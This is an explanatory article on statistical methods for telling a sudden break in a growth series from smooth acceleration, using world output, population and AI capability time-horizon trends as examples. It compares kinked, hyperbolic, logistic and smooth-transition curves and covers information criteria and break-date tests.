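# Telling a Sudden Break from Smooth Acceleration in Growth Data

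## What a break and a smooth acceleration are, and why the difference matters

Many quantities grow in proportion to their own size, including populations, economies and the number of people infected early in an epidemic. Sometimes the growth rate itself rises, either in a jump at one date, called a break, or gradually over the whole period, called a smooth acceleration. The two can produce nearly the same past data but lead to very different forecasts. Economists have debated for decades which one better describes world output since prehistory, and a similar debate has since developed about the abilities of AI systems.

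### One series on two scales

An invented series stands at 100 in year 0, doubles every ten years until year 20, and then doubles every five years. It reaches 200 in year 10, 400 in year 20, 1,600 in year 30 and 6,400 in year 40. On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the line is almost flat for two decades and then rises steeply. That shape is poor evidence of a break, because a series that kept doubling every ten years would look much the same after enough doublings, and the place where it seemed to bend would depend on how far up the vertical axis went.

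A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 3,200 to 6,400. On this scale, the invented series becomes two straight lines that meet at year 20, the second twice as steep as the first.

The slope of a series on this scale is its growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so it appears as a straight line. An economy that grows by 1 percent every year grows exponentially, even though people often use the word for anything fast. Under exponential growth, the time the series takes to double, called the doubling time, is also constant. It equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate. In *Exponential growth*, an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, the logarithm of a case count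 climbs by 0.251 a day, which gives a doubling time of 2.76 days. The invented series has a growth rate of about 0.069 a year at first and 0.139 later, or 7.2 and 14.9 percent when compounded over a full year.

A break is a change in the growth rate, the level or both at a single date. The break in year 20 is a kink, which means the growth rate changes but the level does not jump. A level jump is a one-time rise. If the series had instead jumped from 400 to 600 in year 20 and then kept doubling every ten years, a comparison of year 15 with year 25 would have shown unusually fast growth, but it would have been wrong to expect that pace to continue.

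In superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises over time, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale and doubling times shrink. World population grew this way for a long time. According to Our World in Data (2025), it took nearly seven centuries to double from 250 million in the early ninth century to 500 million in the middle of the sixteenth, and later doublings were faster. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plotted the logarithm of population from year 0 to 1970 and found a strong upward curve, where exponential growth would have given a straight line. A kink also shortens doubling times, so shorter doubling times alone don't distinguish it from smooth acceleration.

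### Three readings of one past

Suppose that a new technology arrived in year 20 of the invented series and, as the break interpretation holds, the growth rate switched from an old value to a new one. The years before the break are then little help in predicting the future, and the best guess is a doubling every five years until something else changes. The underlying causes of a break can be gradual. One commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay on premodern growth, imagined total food as the sum of the food people find and the food they grow. While farming supplies a small share of the total, its growth barely affects the total. Once farming supplies most of the food, the total grows at roughly farming's rate, and over a long timescale the change looks sudden.

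On the smooth reading, nothing unusual happened in year 20. The growth rate was already rising in year 5, and it will be higher in year 60 than in year 40. The usual explanation is a feedback loop, which Holden Karnofsky (2021) describes in *A note on historical economic growth*. More ideas bring more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Old data matter a great deal on this reading because they show how quickly the rate climbs.

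The fast stretch may also be the steep part of an S-curve, in which case it is about to end. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the example of total cases in an epidemic, which multiply until few people remain to catch the disease, then level off. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which starts out nearly exponential and flattens at a ceiling. Its growth rate is highest at the start and only falls from there, so it cannot explain a speed-up by itself. An S-curve can explain one only if it is added to an older, slower trend or has its S shape on a logarithmic scale.

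The table applies the three readings to the invented series. Measurements stop at year 40, and the last two rows are forecasts.

| Year | Measured | Break | Smooth acceleration | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 112 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 185 | 171 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 450 | 414 |
| 30 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,480 | 1,620 |
| 40 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,530 | 6,370 |
| 50 | | 25,600 | 38,800 | 15,400 |
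| 60 | | 102,400 | 310,000 | 23,600 |

The smooth curve is a parabola on the logarithmic scale. Its doubling time shrinks from almost sixteen years at the start to a little over four in year 40 and about three in year 60. The S-curve is a logistic curve on the same scale. The break fits perfectly only because its two lines generated the series. The other curves stay within 15 percent of every measurement.

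Real measurements are often much rougher than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates one ability score of Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, at 289 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 109 to 1,225 minutes. With errors even a tenth that size, nobody could choose among the table's three curves from the first forty years of data. Five years after the last measurement, the forecasts are still fairly close, between 10,600 and 15,300. The highest is two and a half times the lowest after ten years and thirteen times the lowest after twenty.

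The S-curve forecast is the least reliable of the three. The curve in the table has a ceiling of about 31,000. A slightly gentler curve with its midpoint five years later still passes within 12 percent of every measurement, but its ceiling is about 139,000. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

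Nothing grows forever, so it is safe to predict that growth will flatten, but much harder to predict when. Alexander collects forecasts that put the flattening too early, including a long run of official projections that the growth of solar power was about to level off. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to continue when it is about to flatten. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, so anyone who had extended the upward curve of the 1960s would have been badly wrong.

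### Why the question comes up for world output and for AI

The older case is world output, which economists measure as gross world product (GWP), the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman puts it at $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is twice the figure for 2000, whereas the earliest doublings surely took millennia. Growth sped up noticeably with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If those were breaks and the last of them is over, growth could continue at roughly its modern rate. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), describes the conventional expectation as 2.5 percent a year or less. If instead the growth rate has always tended to rise with the size of the economy, extending that trend sends output to infinity around the middle of this century. Roodman does not expect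 this to happen, but takes it as a sign that the system is unstable.

Garfinkel cares about the difference because the future growth rate affects almost every long-run problem, from climate change to rivalry between great powers. Even if past growth rose through sudden breaks, it could speed up again. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes economic history as a succession of eras, each with its own exponential rate, and Karnofsky points out that such a history raises the question of whether a still faster era will follow.

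For AI, the series is only a few years long and the stakes are more immediate. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50 percent probability. GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that large investments and much policy discussion depend on how quickly AI is advancing, and that METR's chart of these horizons helped prompt calls for a slowdown. The doubling time has shrunk. METR (2026) estimates it at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days from 2023 onward.

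Forecasts differ by years depending on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fits a steady exponential trend and an accelerating one to the recent part of the record about equally well. The steady trend reaches tasks that would take a human 125 working years in mid-2032, on average, and the accelerating one reaches them at the end of 2029. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) defend an S-curve here too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argue that the basic abilities of language models had begun to plateau, and that a newer technology, training models to reason step by step, sustained the trend for a while and may plateau too.

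### Whether growth has sped up, and in what shape

People who argue about these series often confuse whether growth has sped up at all with what shape the speed-up has.

A speed-up is easy to detect. The invented series grew fourfold in its first twenty years and sixteenfold in the next twenty, a difference too large for an error of 15 percent to explain, and one that is visible without choosing a curve. It is harder to tell whether the speed-up was sudden or smooth, because the two curves differ much less. In year 20 the kinked line is at 400 and the parabola at 450, and most of the evidence about shape in the first forty years comes from gaps of that size. An observer therefore needs precise measurements around the supposed break, or measurements from long after it, when the curves are further apart.

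A researcher can therefore be sure that growth sped up without knowing whether it did so suddenly or smoothly. For example, the growth rate of world output certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel judges that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long-standing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reaches a similar position on AI. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of its four measures, but several different curves performed well on each measure, and Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate.

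The most common mistake is to conclude that a break took place because a kinked line fits the data better than a single straight line. Any upward bend will favour two segments over one, whether the bend is sharp or gradual. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI made this comparison for the top scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number. The kinked line fit better, with its slope rising from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024. This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but not that it did so suddenly rather than gradually, because the analysis didn't include a smoothly accelerating curve. Epoch AI listed this omission among the analysis's limitations.

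The opposite mistake is to see that growth has sped up and conclude that it follows a law of smooth acceleration. Garfinkel thinks a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer makes this mistake. The paper holds that growth has long risen in proportion to the size of the human population, but Garfinkel argues that its main regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman disagreed with him about what a regression can test. Any curve can fit any data if the errors are allowed to take any form, but a curve of the wrong shape tends to leave errors in the same direction for long stretches. For example, an S-curve that flattens in 1950, fitted to a population that kept growing, will be too low year after year. Kremer had checked the errors for patterns, so Roodman thinks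 the regressions did test the curve's shape to some extent. This check works only if the researcher first specifies both the curve and the kind of error it allows.

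## Writing down the rival curves

A growth model consists of a formula for the trend and a rule for the errors around it. The trend is easiest to write in terms of ln y, the natural logarithm of the series, because the slope of ln y is the growth rate. Exponential growth is then the straight line ln y = α + βt, where t is time, α sets the starting level and β is the growth rate.

The simplest error rule is that each measurement's error is random and independent of its neighbours' errors, but this is rarely true of long series. Good years cluster, and a cluster near the end of the record can look like a bend in the trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted rival curves to six measures of computing, storage and bandwidth, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The errors from straight-line fits were clearly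 not independent, so they allowed errors close together in time to be correlated. Their rule has two parameters, one for the size of the errors and one for how quickly the correlation fades. The parameter counts below cover only the trend.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln y = α + βt | 2 | Constant |
| Kink | ln y = α + βt + δ·max(0, t − τ) | 4 | β before date τ, β + δ after it |
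| Kink and level jump | As above, plus J after date τ | 5 | As above |
| Sum of exponentials | y = P·e^(pt) + Q·e^(qt) | 4 | Climbs gradually from p to q |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = a·y^(1+B) | 3 | Rises with the level, without limit, by a finite date |
| Quadratic | ln y = α + βt + ct² | 3 | Rises by 2c every year |
| Double exponential | ln y = α + h·e^(θt) | 3 | Grows exponentially |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 3 | Falls from r to zero |

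### Piecewise exponentials

The term max(0, t − τ) is zero up to the break date τ and then equals the number of years since the break. For the invented series that doubled every ten years and then every five, τ is 20 and both β and δ are 0.069. A level jump adds a constant J to ln y after the break. If the series had jumped from 400 to 600 and then kept growing at its old rate, J would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and δ would be zero.

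The break date, τ, causes most of the trouble in fitting. For any given τ, ordinary linear regression finds the other parameters, but finding τ requires a search through candidate dates, which will return a best date even for a series that never broke. Ferreira and Zocchi (2020), in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*, warn that standard methods of estimation and inference fail when the date is unknown. One reason is that without a break δ is zero, so every τ gives the same curve and there is no true date to find. If the model allows a level jump, with the two lines free to start at any height, every break date between two neighbouring measurements fits equally well. With only three or four measurements after the break, it is also hard to tell a jump followed by the old growth from a kink followed by faster growth.

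Outside knowledge can replace the search for a break date. Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. This takes four parameters, because the type of model determines which line applies and no date has to be estimated. Nagy and colleagues had no such dividing line, so they let the computer choose the date, mindful of the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that hand-picked segments can support any story. They still expected the piecewise curve to forecast poorly. Once a modeller has allowed two trends, the formula doesn't rule out a third or indicate when it would start.

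### A fast sector inside a slow one

A sum of exponentials describes two sectors that each grow at a constant rate, p for the slow one and q for the fast one. The total grows at an average of the two rates, weighted by the sectors' current shares. If the fast sector's share is s, the growth rate of the total is

g = (1 − s)·p + s·q

Suppose the fast sector makes up 1 percent of an economy and always grows by 5 percent a year, while the rest always grows by 1 percent. Total growth starts at 1.04 percent, so someone looking only at the total would not notice the fast sector. After 60 years the fast sector's share is 10 percent and total growth is 1.4 percent. The two sectors are equal in size after 115 years, when total growth is 3 percent. By year 170 total growth has reached 4.6 percent, more than four times its starting rate.

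Hanson looks for hidden sectors of this kind in economic history. Populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century.

The formula leaves no freedom over how gradual the change is. The ratio of the fast sector to the slow one grows at the rate q − p, so the fast sector's share always takes about 4.4/(q − p) years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, which is 110 years in the example. Hanson's first version needed an additional term, hard to interpret, that seemed to serve only to slow one transition down. The remedy is to combine the sectors, here called x and z, in a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

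y = (x^k + z^k)^(1/k)

With k = 1 this is the plain sum. Doubling k halves the length of the transition, and as k grows without limit the total becomes the larger of the two sectors, which gives a kink. Values below 1 lengthen the transition. Hanson interprets a high k as a new sector that replaces the old one and a low k as two sectors that help each other grow.

Both versions are weak because the fast sector makes up so little of the early data. If that sector had started at half the size and grown by 6.2 percent a year instead of 5, the total would have stayed within 1 percent of the example's for the first 60 years but been 50 percent larger by year 115.

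### Growth that rises with the level

If more output leads to faster growth, the simplest assumption is that the growth rate is proportional to some power of the level, g = a·y^B. Multiplying by y gives the equation

dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

The exponent B measures the strength of the feedback. When y doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B. If B = 0, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

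To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from a starting level y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − a·B·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the time

t* = y₀^(−B) / (a·B) = 1/(B·g₀)

where g₀ = a·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start. As y^(−B) approaches zero, y itself grows beyond every bound, so the curve reaches infinity at t*. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

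Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last by the same factor. At any moment the time left is 1/(B·g). A doubling of y multiplies g by 2^B, so it cuts the time left to 2^(−B) of what it was. Each doubling therefore uses up the same fraction of the time left and takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. For B = 0.55 that factor is 0.68. An economy now growing by 3 percent a year has 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, left. Its next four doublings take roughly 19, 13, 9 and 6 years, and all its future doublings together take about 61.

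Roodman's projected date, around the middle of this century, is earlier because his fitted curve implies faster growth than the world economy has recently had. With B at 0.55, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would already have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019.

The end date is very sensitive to both inputs. Moving B two standard errors either way, to 0.45 or 0.65, changes the 61 years to 74 or 51. With growth of 2 percent instead of 3, the wait is 91 years. Nagy and colleagues fitted the same curve to their six technologies and found acceleration in every one, but the margins of error were so wide that the singularity dates were useless. The best-known estimate is from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the curve to two thousand years of population figures. As Roodman recounts, they predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population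 growth has instead been slowing since the late 1960s. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the formula has to stop holding at some point before t*, but we can't use it to work out when.

Plotting the doubling time, 0.693/g, helps to check whether a hyperbolic curve suits a series. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls in a straight line towards zero. With B = 0.55, it shortens by 0.38 years every year.

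### Acceleration without an end date

Growth can keep accelerating and still be finite at every date. Under the quadratic curve, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whatever the level of the series. Under the double exponential, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed for computing, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Differentiating its formula gives g = θ·(ln y − α), so growth again depends on the level, but on its logarithm instead of a power. This dependence is too weak to make the series infinite at any finite date. Roodman notes that a 1988 model of population and technology by Lee has solutions of this type.

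The next table shows each curve's growth rate in percent. All the rates start at 3 percent a year and initially rise by 0.05 percentage points a year.

| Year | Quadratic | Double exponential | Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 17.1 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 300 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 15.6 | none |

A decade of data would not separate the rival curves. Nagy and colleagues had far longer records and still could not reject either the hyperbolic curve or the kinked one in favour of the other. Their fitted curves lay close together over the years with data and diverged widely afterwards.

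The quadratic is easy to fit but gives strange results when extended backwards. The parabola that came within 15 percent of every point of the invented series implies zero growth fifteen years before the series begins, and shrinkage before that. The double exponential's parameters are hard to estimate when acceleration is mild. The best θ is then close to zero, and α and h take enormous values in opposite directions while the curve hardly changes.

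The names of these curves can mislead when the data are already in logarithms. Epoch AI fits its candidates to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the curve it calls exponential is a double exponential for the horizon itself. Its hyperbolic curve has the form a + b/(t₀ − t) on the logarithmic scale, which implies a horizon that grows faster near the end date t₀ than the hyperbola derived above.

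### The logistic curve and its ceiling

In the logistic formula, K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the date of the midpoint. The growth rate at any time is r·(1 − y/K), so it falls linearly toward zero as the level y rises toward K. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (Elitzur, 2022) sets the boundary between free and hindered growth at the point where the growth rate has dropped to half its initial value. On the logistic curve this is the midpoint, where the level is half the ceiling.

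Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost purely exponential, and the ceiling K has little effect on it. Take two populations that start at about 1 and have the same initial growth rate, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 2,000. When unlimited growth would have brought both to 100, they are at 91 and 95. A 5 percent measurement error can hide that difference, and so can a small adjustment to r. By the time unlimited growth would have reached 1,000, the populations are at 500 and 667, and the ceilings are much easier to tell apart.

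*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that early data reveal what drives the growth but very little about what will slow it, so a little noise leaves the ceiling and the midpoint very uncertain. For some families of S-curves, even perfect early data would not help, because the slowing force has not yet affected the data. The paper also cites work on epidemics in which fits became reliable only after new cases had peaked, which happens at the midpoint of a logistic curve. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a logistic fit to early and middle data gave an estimate of the ceiling, but with an extremely wide confidence region.

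The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. A ceiling can also turn out to be temporary. The review shows American COVID-19 infections between March and July 2020 as two successive logistic steps.

Waiting for the midpoint is not always enough to estimate the ceiling, either. The logistic curve assumes that the slowdown mirrors the speed-up, and Elitzur points out that much of the data on the spread of innovations lacks this symmetry. An S-curve meant to explain an acceleration is S-shaped on the logarithmic scale and needs a fourth parameter for its floor. The S-curve fitted to the invented series had its midpoint near year 30, ten years before the last measurement, but its ceiling was still very uncertain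 because a modest error in the logarithm of the ceiling is a large error in the ceiling itself.

### Models with a parameter for abruptness

A researcher who fits a kink and a parabola separately has to choose between two extremes. The alternative is a single formula that includes both, with one parameter for how long the change took. Bacon and Watts published an early version in 1971. In the notation used here, it is

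ln y = θ₀ + θ₁·(t − τ) + θ₂·(t − τ)·tanh((t − τ)/w)

where θ₁ is the average of the old and new growth rates and θ₂ is half the difference between them. The function tanh climbs from −1 to +1, quickly if w is small and slowly if w is large. As w shrinks to zero the curve becomes a kink at τ. It has five parameters, one more than the kink.

For any w above zero, this version makes the growth rate dip below its old value before the transition and overshoot its new value afterwards, each time by a tenth of the total change. Ferreira and Zocchi report that many statisticians have criticised this bulge because real data often don't show it. Other smoothing functions avoid it. One that Ferreira and Zocchi list is, on a logarithmic scale, the same curve as Hanson's CES combination, with w equal to 1/(k·(q − p)). Hanson's model of a fast sector overtaking a slow one is therefore also a model of a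 transition with an adjustable width.

Smooth-transition regression, a related method developed in economics largely by Timo Teräsvirta, blends an old regime into a new one with a weight that follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1. When the weight depends on the date, one trend line gradually replaces another, and a very fast transition gives a break in both slope and level. Leybourne, Newbold and Vougas (1998), in *Unit roots and smooth transitions*, added such trends to standard tests that had previously allowed only abrupt breaks. Greenaway, Leybourne and Sapsford (2000), in *Smooth Transitions and GDP Growth in the European Union*, then applied them to the output of twelve countries and found a role for a smooth transition in two-thirds of the cases.

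Bent-cable regression is the easiest version to picture. Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge (2006), in *Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications*, join two straight lines with a piece of a parabola:

ln y = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·q(t)

Here q(t) is zero before τ − w, equals (t − τ + w)²/(4w) from τ − w to τ + w, and equals t − τ after that. The growth rate starts at β₁, rises linearly over a window of 2w years, and then stays at β₁ + β₂. If w = 0, the curve has a kink at τ. If the window covers the whole record, the curve is a pure quadratic. Telling a sudden break from smooth acceleration therefore means estimating the size of w.

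The width also has a natural interpretation as the spread of dates on which different regions' growth rates jump. If an economy consists of many regions and their jump dates are spread evenly between τ − w and τ + w, the average of the regions' logarithms is exactly a bent cable. The total can therefore show a wide transition even if every region's growth breaks abruptly. Ferreira and Zocchi derive the other smooth models in a similar way from other distributions of jump dates.

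### Why the width is hard to estimate

Only measurements taken during the transition reveal much about its width. If a change took four months and the data are annual, there may be no such measurement, and every width from zero to several months fits about equally well. *Parameter identification in the logistic STAR model* (Ekner and Nejstgaard, 2013) proves a version of this for smooth-transition models in which the switch depends on the previous value of the series. The likelihood, which measures how well each parameter value explains the data, becomes flat as the transition sharpens. In one simulated series of 150 observations, the likelihood was highest for an abrupt transition even though the true one was slow.

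They also simulated much longer series with a fast but smooth transition, and compared the smooth and abrupt models using a score that penalises the extra parameter. The score favoured the smooth model in 1 percent of series with 1,000 observations, 6 percent of those with 100,000, and all of those with a million. These figures depend heavily on the set-up, since 10,000 observations were nearly enough when the switching threshold was in a different place. But few historical series have even a thousand points.

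If a transition is so wide that the bend covers the whole record, the data follow a parabola and include neither end of the bend. Countless combinations of τ and w produce that same parabola. Chiu and colleagues prove that their estimates become reliable as data accumulate if observations fall inside the bend and in two separate stretches of each straight section. A series that is still accelerating has no second straight section yet, so nobody can tell how wide its transition will be.

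Their main example is the collapse of the sockeye salmon in Rivers Inlet, British Columbia, with 21 observations. The best-fitting bend ran from 1986 to 1998, but a sharp kink in 1993 and a parabola over the entire record were also highly consistent with the data. More data did not rule out the rival curves where the scatter was large. A kink, a bend and many pure parabolas all fitted acceptably to 934 observations of family heights that Francis Galton collected in the nineteenth century. Sonderegger explains in *bent.cable*, the documentation for a program that fits these models, that the program tries a grid of values because the likelihood often has "a very flat ridge instead of definite peak".

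Precise measurements can distinguish a kink from a smooth bend. In an experiment on water flowing down an incline, 29 measurements with very little scatter ruled out a kink with more than 98 percent confidence. Chiu and colleagues simulated data with scatter like that of the salmon data. The likelihood had ridges or plateaus in more than 60 percent of runs, whether the true change was sharp or smooth, and in nearly all the other runs a kink remained possible. When they simulated a smooth bend with very small errors, the likelihood had a single clear peak in all 15,000 runs.

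Data can rule out a kink, but even excellent data can't confirm one, because a narrow enough bend will always fit as well. In the simulations with a true kink and tiny errors, the best estimate of the bend's width was zero in fewer than 70 percent of runs. Chiu and colleagues therefore advise against calling a change abrupt based only on a kinked fit. For the salmon, they would want independent evidence of a sudden cause, such as a jump in the number of predators.

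## Comparing the fits with information criteria

A straight line is a kink with no change of slope, and also a quadratic with no curvature, so the best-fitting kink and the best-fitting quadratic are always at least as close to the data as the best-fitting line. Even if growth never changed, a few chance errors near one end of the record will make a slight bend fit better than none. The usual measure of misfit is the residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared distances between the measurements and the curve. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every measurement and bring the RSS to zero, but it then fits the errors as well as the trend and will predict badly. Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, and the curve with the lowest total ranks best.

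### Three scores and the questions they answer

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the early 1970s, is

AIC = −2 ln L + 2K

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of a model and K is the number of estimated parameters. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance throughout, the formula for n measurements becomes, apart from a constant,

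AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K

Burnham and Anderson (2004) point out in *Multimodel Inference* that K has to include the error variance, so K is 3 for a straight line, 4 for a quadratic and 5 for a kink.

AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter corrects for overfitting. A superfluous parameter adapts to the errors in the data, which on average raises the log-likelihood of those data by half a unit and lowers that of fresh data by half a unit, because the fresh errors are different. The fit therefore overstates a model's accuracy by one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, and the penalty is 2 because AIC multiplies the log-likelihood by −2. AIC thus estimates how well each fitted curve would predict fresh data from the same process. For a growth series, that means new measurements of the same years, not measurements of later years, where the rival curves diverge.

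The calculation holds only for large samples. A corrected version, AICc, adds a term that matters when measurements are few:

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc, the version of AIC corrected for small samples, unless the number of measurements is more than about 40 times the number of estimated parameters in the largest model. If the largest model is a kink, that means more than about 200 measurements. They call using plain AIC on smaller samples a pervasive mistake.

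The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a penalty that grows with the sample:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + K ln n

BIC assumes that one of the candidates generated the data and that all were equally likely beforehand. Differences in BIC then show roughly how probable each candidate is given the data. The penalty per parameter rises from 3.0 with 20 measurements to 6.9 with 1,000. If the true trend is a straight line, a quadratic will beat it on AIC about 16 percent of the time, however large the sample. The quadratic will win on BIC less than 1 percent of the time with 1,000 measurements, and even less often with more.

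Burnham and Anderson give little weight to BIC's ability to find the true model among the candidates, because they regard every model as an approximation. This is a reasonable objection for growth data, since no economy has ever followed an exact parabola. But a researcher who asks whether a break happened at all wants to know which account is true, and BIC is better suited to that question.

### Twenty measurements and three curves

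Suppose 20 yearly measurements give the following residual sums of squares on the logarithmic scale. These invented numbers correspond to typical errors of 13 to 17 percent.

| Curve | K | RSS | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 0.60 | −64.1 | −62.6 | −61.1 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 0.40 | −70.2 | −67.6 | −66.3 |
| Kink | 5 | 0.35 | −70.9 | −66.6 | −65.9 |

For the kink, 20 × ln(0.35/20) is −80.9. Adding 2 × 5 gives an AIC of −70.9. The small-sample term is 2 × 5 × 6/14, or 4.3, which brings AICc to −66.6. For BIC, the penalty added to −80.9 is 5 × ln 20, or 15.0, which gives −65.9.

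The kink has the best AIC, and the quadratic has the best BIC. The kink improves the fit term by 2.7 points over the quadratic, but its extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 points under AIC, 3.0 under BIC and 3.6 under AICc. The AICc penalty is the largest because the sample is so small.

Only the differences between scores matter. Burnham and Anderson have seen AIC values range from −600 to 340,000, and a gap of 10 means the same anywhere in that range. By their rule of thumb, a model within 2 points of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none. Here the kink and the quadratic are tied, within a point of each other on every score. The straight line is 5 to 7 points behind the best model.

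The differences are often more useful when converted into weights. A model's weight is exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its score and the best score, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. With AICc, the quadratic gets 59 percent, the kink 36 percent and the line 5 percent. With BIC, they get 52, 44 and 4 percent. A researcher who had left out the quadratic would have seen the kink beat the line on all three scores and might have announced a break.

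### Leaving out one measurement at a time

A Bayesian fit produces a whole range of plausible parameter values, so a score that depends on the single best fit throws much of the result away. The usual replacement is the leave-one-out predictive density. The analyst removes one measurement, fits the model to the others, and records the probability density that the model assigns to the missing value, averaged over all the plausible parameter values. After doing this for every measurement, the analyst adds up the logarithms:

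LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all measurements except yᵢ)

Higher totals are better, and multiplying them by −2 puts them on the same scale as AIC. The rescaled total nearly equals AIC for a sound model with many independent measurements and weak prior assumptions.

Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't require counting parameters, because a flexible curve follows each measurement closely when the fit includes it and misses by more when the fit leaves it out. For a straight line fitted to 20 evenly spaced measurements, the last measurement is 1.23 times as far from the line fitted without it as from the line fitted with it. For a quadratic, the factor is 1.59. The method also handles a break date better than AIC does, since it averages over all the dates that remain plausible. The statistical reanalysis of METR's data described earlier uses this score to compare its trends.

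The drawback for growth curves is that a missing measurement usually has neighbours on both sides. Filling a gap is much easier than predicting what comes after the last measurement, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### A break date found by search

The kink's K of 5 includes the break date. If the researcher had picked the date by looking at the chart and then fitted the kink as if the date had been known all along, K would drop to 4, the same as for the quadratic, and the kink would lead by 2.7 points on all three scores. But choosing a date by eye is a search of the data, just as a computer search is, so the date must count toward K unless the researcher would have named it without seeing the series.

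Counting the break date as one parameter may still penalize the break model too little if the series has no break. The calculation behind AIC's penalty no longer applies when there is no true date to find. The search then picks whichever of the many candidate dates best fits the errors.

Robert Davies addressed this problem in papers of 1977 and 1987, and in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (2002) he extended the results to linear models with unknown error variance. His method puts an upper limit on the probability that the best of all the candidate dates would look so good by chance. Muggeo, in *davies.test*, the documentation for a program that applies the method to changes of slope, notes that the test is slightly conservative because it uses this upper limit. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is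 Present Only Under the Alternative*, showed how to construct tests with good average power for a break at an unknown date, where the classical optimality results for the standard tests fail.

A worked example in Bruce Hansen's *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (2015) shows how much this matters. Hansen looked for a kink in the relation between economic growth and government debt in the United States, using 218 years of data from 1792 to 2009. The unknown was a level of debt instead of a date, but the statistical problem is the same. The best-fitting kink was at a debt of 43.8 percent of GDP. His test statistic was 5.66. This is the proportional rise in the RSS when the kink is removed, multiplied by the number of observations.

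If Hansen had known the threshold in advance, standard tables would have given a p-value of about 0.02. Treating it as one more ordinary parameter would have given about 0.06. To find the right figure, he simulated the search itself:

1. Fit the straight-line model and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a normal distribution, which gives artificial data with no kink.
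3. Search these data for the best kink, exactly as in the real data, and compute the same statistic.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the artificial statistic is at least as large as the real one.

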